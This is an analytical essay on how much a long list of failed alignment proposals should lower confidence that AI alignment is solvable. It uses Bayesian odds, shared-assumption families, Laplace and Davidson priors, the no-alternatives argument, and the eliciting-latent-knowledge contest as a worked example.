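Bayes' rule converts a run of failures into a change in confidence, but it needs two inputs. One is p, the probability, before anyone tries, that the problem is solvable. The other is L, the probability that every attempt would fail if the problem is solvable. An unsolvable problem defeats every attempt for certain, so

confidence afterwards = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

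The calculation is easier with odds, because the failures multiply the odds of solvability by L. If L is 1/4, even odds fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. Overlap between attempts makes L larger, so their failures lower confidence less.

### Fifty failures and one shared assumption

Suppose p, the probability that the problem is solvable, is 0.5, and each attempt at a solvable problem has a 0.1 chance of success. If the problem is solvable, fifty independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so fifty failures lower confidence that it is solvable from 0.5 to about 0.005.

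Now suppose all fifty attempts need the same assumption, which has a 0.5 chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has an independent 0.1 chance of success. Then

L = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.503

and confidence falls only to 0.33. Further failures in this family shrink the second term, which is already tiny, and leave the first term as it was. Even a million of them could not push confidence below one third.

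This floor depends on how plausible the assumption was. The floor would be 0.09 if the assumption had a 0.9 chance of being true, and 0.44 if it had a 0.2 chance. A long list of failures is therefore weak evidence if every attempt relied on the same doubtful assumption.

Five independent families of ten attempts each are stronger evidence. If each family depends on its own assumption, which has an even chance of being true, all ten attempts in one family fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10, or about 0.674. All five families fail with probability 0.674^5, or about 0.139, which lowers confidence to 0.12.

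The evidence-equivalent number is the number of independent failures that would give the same L. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, then

evidence-equivalent number = ln L / ln(1 − s)

| Fifty failures | L | Confidence afterwards | Evidence-equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Five families of ten | 0.139 | 0.12 | 18.7 |
| One family | 0.503 | 0.33 | 6.5 |

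The family-share formula would give effective numbers of 5 and 1 for the last two rows. The evidence-equivalent numbers are higher because ten failed attempts test a family more thoroughly than one does.

The evidence-equivalent numbers also depend on the success chance s. An attempt that needs a doubtful assumption has a 0.05 chance of success overall, not 0.1. The five families count as 38.4 independent attempts with a 0.05 chance each, and the one family counts as 13.4. Anyone who reports an evidence-equivalent number should therefore state the success chance used to calculate it. The confidence values, 0.12 and 0.33, do not depend on this choice.

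A weak correlation is enough to produce the difference. In the one-family case, two attempts both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, compared with 0.05² = 0.0025 if they were independent. Dividing the gap between these probabilities by the variance of one outcome, 0.05 × 0.95, gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.05. Someone who measured a correlation that low might well ignore it, but treating the attempts as independent would lower confidence to 0.07 after fifty failures, instead of 0.33.

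The formula can also be used to estimate the value of the next attempt. Assuming the problem is solvable, fifty failures in one family reduce the probability that the family's assumption is true to about 0.005. A fifty-first attempt in that family is about a hundred times less likely to succeed than the first attempt in a new family with the same starting chances, and its failure would be about a hundred times less informative.

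The formula must use the assumption's probability *if the problem is solvable*. If every possible solution needs the assumption, then it is true whenever the problem is solvable. Its probability in the formula is then 1, and the attempts that share it count as independent, so features that any solution would need should not count as overlap.

Shared critics have the same effect as shared assumptions. If one judge assessed all fifty attempts, and there is a 0.1 chance that even a working solution would fail this judge's standards, L cannot fall below 0.1. Fifty otherwise independent failures would then leave confidence at 0.09 instead of 0.005.

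### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Nobody knows whether an attempt at alignment has a 10% chance of success, and accounting for that uncertainty can change the answer as much as a shared assumption does.

Treating every success chance s between 0 and 1 as equally likely is one way to express ignorance, but it is far too optimistic for a hard research problem because it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Under this assumption, L is the average of (1 − s)^50 over that range, which is 1/51, and fifty failures leave confidence at 0.02.

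Another way is to use a log-uniform distribution, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so a success chance between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as probable as one between 0.1 and 1. With limits of 0.0001 and 1, L is about 0.51, and confidence after fifty failures is 0.34.

The first attempt has about an 11% chance of success under this log-uniform distribution, almost the same as the fixed 10% that led to a confidence of 0.005. Confidence falls less here because the chance is unknown, and half of the distribution lies below 0.01, where fifty failures are unsurprising. The result is close to that of the one-family case, even though the pairwise correlation is about 0.44 instead of 0.05, so pairwise correlation alone does not determine how far confidence should fall.

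Confidence also falls slowly as failures accumulate, from 0.43 after 5 failures to 0.34 after 50, 0.21 after 500 and 0.06 after 5,000. Raising the lower limit to 0.01 would reduce confidence after 50 failures to 0.11, and lowering the limit to one in a million would increase confidence to 0.40. There is rarely much evidence for choosing one limit over another.

If the fifty attempts also share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, L rises to about 0.76, and the fifty failures lower confidence only slightly, to 0.43.

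In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt applies the same idea to effort instead of attempts. He treats a problem as having a threshold, so that people solve it once they have spent a certain amount of resources and not before. When they don't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold, he suggests giving every doubling of total effort the same chance of reaching it. If x and y are the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, then

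chance of success by the time people have spent z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

One of his examples of such a problem is writing down a concrete description of human values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for a solvable alignment problem lies between 100 and 10 million person-years, and that people have spent 10,000. That effort covers two of the five orders of magnitude, so the chance that they would have succeeded by now is 0.4. L is 0.6, so confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

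This approach doesn't require deciding what counts as an attempt. But it treats all effort as equally useful, which Cotton-Barratt acknowledges is a simplification. Ten thousand person-years on one idea would lower confidence as much as the same effort spread over ten ideas, so anyone who suspects a shared assumption has to account for it separately. Cotton-Barratt also warns against using the model when people have relevant knowledge that it leaves out. For example, a method that is slow but certain to work may already put an upper limit on the problem's difficulty.

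### What counts as a trial

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. If each year since 1956 is one trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

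Davidson rejects this result. The rule implies that researchers who started in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Its answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, even though the research is the same.

How far a list of failed alignment proposals should lower confidence depends on what counts as one trial. Under Laplace's rule, fifty failed papers leave confidence in solvability at 0.02 if each paper is a trial. If the papers came from five research programmes and each programme is a trial, the same evidence leaves confidence at 0.14.

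Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability of success for a whole period of work before dividing it into trials. If someone judges that the first ten years of effort had a 10% chance of success, splitting those years into more trials lowers each trial's chance and leaves the forecast nearly the same. For alignment, one could estimate the chance that a decade's proposals together would contain a solution. It would then matter much less whether the decade produced ten programmes or fifty papers.

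He replaces Laplace's 50% with a *first-trial probability*, which describes how easy the task looked before anyone tried it. A second number, the *virtual successes*, controls how quickly failures lower that estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, all of the first n trials fail with probability

L = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table shows this formula's results for fifty failed attempts at a problem with a starting confidence of 0.5.

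| First-trial probability | L | Confidence after fifty failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1/10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1/100 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 1/300 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Davidson's central value for AGI is 1/300 per year, and he gives an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be built. With yearly trials alone, 64 failures would raise that weight to only about 12%. He concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it by 2036, and that anyone who thought AGI by 2036 was very unlikely must have expected a long wait from the start. Similarly, if people thought each attempt at an alignment problem had a 1 in 300 chance of success, fifty failures are close to what they expected whether or not the problem can be solved.

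The user of this method still has to make the hardest judgment, choosing the first-trial probability. Davidson calls it the most important input and sets it by comparison with other ambitious technologies. The framework also assumes a constant chance of success on each trial and leaves out evidence about how close researchers are. The model can still show how sensitive a conclusion is to the definition of a "first trial", though a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the framework, calls it useless because that definition isn't clear-cut. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* offers a correction for the dependence on units. But it recommends using prior knowledge when success probably takes a long time and the observation period has been short, which is arguably the case in alignment.

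### The comparison with perpetual motion

People who compare aligned AI to a perpetual motion machine start with how long people have been trying to build each. Inventors spent centuries trying new arrangements of weights or wheels, though no arrangement could have worked. Alignment researchers have been proposing designs for more than two decades without a generally accepted solution. On this view, researchers should find out whether any solution is possible before they propose more designs.

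The usual reply to a long record of failure is that people have tried only a few distinct ideas. If so, the record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, but the problem may still be unsolvable. Many perpetual motion machines, for example, were versions of the overbalanced wheel, which has weights that are supposed to pull harder on one side than the other. On the numbers used above, failures in that one family could not have lowered confidence that perpetual motion was possible from one half to below one third, even though it is impossible.

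Flight had a similar record of failure but turned out to be possible. Many early inventors copied the flapping wings of birds. In 1799 George Cayley sketched a design with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, the principle successful aeroplanes use. An observer in 1790 could have listed many failures for either problem, but could not have told from the number of failures which problem had a solution.

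Physicists now reject perpetual motion machines because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design, including untried families of designs. A result like that lowers confidence far more than another refuted design does. Alignment has no accepted result of this kind. Any proposed impossibility argument also has to address the actual requirement, since a proof that nobody can guarantee safety forever would not rule out meeting Yudkowsky's weaker standard.

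The comparison does support spending some effort on impossibility proofs. A successful proof would settle the question for the requirements it covered. If many serious attempts at a proof failed, that would be mild evidence that the problem is solvable, again discounted for overlap between the attempts.

### When the searchers may be the reason

The no-alternatives argument treats a failed search for rivals as support for an existing theory. It is the closest thing philosophers have to a formal theory of failed searches. Dawid and colleagues developed it for theories that scientists can't yet test, and they give string theory as an example in their 2014 summary for Oxford University Press.

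The theorem needs only modest conditions. Having more possible rivals must never raise the probability that the search fails or the probability that the existing theory is right. The searchers must also have some chance of detecting additional rivals, meaning that in at least one case having more rivals would make failure less likely. The result holds even for someone who suspects, but isn't certain, that there are infinitely many rivals.

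But the theorem establishes only the direction of the change. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the support might be negligible. The same objection applies to alignment. If a group had a 95% chance of failing at a solvable problem, its failure lowers confidence that the problem is solvable only from 50% to about 49%. Christiano made essentially this point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on corrigibility. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field.

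That reply depends on the field's past successes. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid proposes using the field's track record to judge whether a theory has no known rivals because few exist or because scientists were not "diligent or clever enough" to find them. If similar theories in the field, also without known rivals, usually turned out to be right when experiments tested them, scientists' limited ability is a poor explanation for the lack of rivals. He thinks the no-alternatives argument can't provide significant support without this kind of evidence.

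Alignment researchers have no comparable record of similar problems where they searched hard, concluded that no solution existed, and later learned whether they were right. Without one, it remains quite possible that a solution exists but the people who have looked for it aren't able to find it.

This possibility enters the Bayesian model through an assumption that every family shares, which is that present researchers can find a solution if one exists. If there is a 0.3 chance that a solvable problem is beyond them, then L for the five families of ten rises from 0.139 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.139, or about 0.40, and confidence ends at 0.28 instead of 0.12. Confidence could not fall below 0.23 however many attempts or families the same researchers added. Attempts by searchers with different abilities would remove this floor, and those searchers could include AI systems if they turn out to think differently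 enough.

In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti makes the more basic objection that every theory has rivals. He describes two ways scientists come to believe otherwise. Sometimes they define the problem so narrowly that only one candidate qualifies. At other times they compare candidates and dismiss the less developed ones, although a young programme with few researchers could hardly have produced as many results as a large one. Either way, he argues, the claim that a theory has no rivals reflects a consensus that came from other judgments, and using the claim as evidence only strengthens that consensus.

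A claim that every approach to alignment has failed can arise in the same two ways, by excluding some methods and by counting unfinished work as failed. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge excluded methods that needed much more computation, and a reviewer could easily dismiss a small programme because it had not yet produced much. Oriti's objection is strongest against a count that mixes unfinished proposals with refuted ones. It is weaker if critics have shown that each attempt on the list fails, because the list then records more than opinion.

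Oriti recommends responding to an apparent lack of rivals by developing more of them. People can follow this advice about what to work on while also lowering their confidence. Both responses suit the one-family case, where confidence has fallen by a third and a new family is about a hundred times more promising than another attempt in the old one.

### Open problems that AI systems have solved

Mathematics offers a partial test of how well past failure predicts unsolvability, because AI systems have recently solved some problems that people had left open. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system could multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for more than fifty years nobody had found a method with fewer multiplications that also works block by block on larger matrices. Anyone can check the new method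 by multiplying it out. Decades of failure by experts did not mean that 49 was the minimum.

Other cases are weaker evidence because few people may have tried. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution. In January 2026, AI systems did solve Erdős's problem 728, with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, but there had been little earlier work on the problem.

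Using such cases properly requires knowing how many serious attempts each problem has received, but mathematicians rarely publish their failures. A problem is called "open" whether three people tried it for an afternoon in the 1970s or hundreds of specialists have failed to solve it, as with P versus NP.

The solved problems are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies announce successes more readily than failures and AI systems do best where a computer can check the answer. If a system solved 10 out of 100 problems that had been open for decades, we would know that at least 10% were solvable all along, but we would learn little about the other 90. Some might need ideas that neither people nor current systems tend to produce.

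Mathematics and alignment also differ in what counts as a solution. Mathematicians consider a conjecture solved whether someone proves or refutes it. A proof that alignment is impossible would also settle the question, but under the definition used for alignment it would show that the problem is unsolvable. The mathematical record is therefore better evidence that long-standing questions can be answered than that the answers will be the ones people hope for.

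### From a list of failures to an estimate

A reader with a real list of failed proposals can estimate confidence in five steps.

1. Fix the requirements, and keep only the attempts that someone has shown do not meet them.
2. Group the attempts into families, and note any assumption or critic that several families share.
3. Estimate the chance that each shared assumption is true if the problem is solvable, and the chance that an attempt succeeds if its assumptions hold.
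4. Calculate L, and repeat the calculation with high and low values for each input.
5. Report the range, and say which inputs change it most.

The 29 prize entries in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge can serve as an example. They fall into families of 16, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The starting confidence is Christiano's 50% estimate for a worst-case solution. This calculation counts all the entries as failures, although the judges were unsure about some of the counterexamples.

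Suppose each family has its own assumption with a 0.5 chance of being true, and each entry has a 0.1 chance of success if its family's assumption holds. L is then about 0.32, and confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.24. About 11 independent failures would lower confidence by the same amount, whereas the family-share formula gives an effective number of 2.7. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range of values | Confidence afterwards |
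|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| Chance that a family's assumption is true | 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Chance of success per entry if the assumption is true | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Grouping | 29 separate families to a single family | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Chance that the report every entrant read ruled out whatever would work | 0 to 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.34 |

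The grouping matters less here than the starting confidence or the plausibility of the assumptions. Even treating every entry as its own family changes the answer by only 0.06. Grouping would matter more for a longer list of attempts that each had a good chance of success.

The 0.1 chance per entry is probably too high, since entrants had at most a few months. If the chance is 0.01, the whole contest lowers confidence only from 0.5 to 0.46.

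Changing the first three inputs together gives estimates of solvability from 0.02 to 0.79, a range too wide to be much use. Much of that width comes from the starting confidence, which readers will disagree about whatever the contest produced. Publishing L is therefore more useful, because readers can multiply their own starting odds by it. L ranges from 0.08 to 0.95 over the same values.
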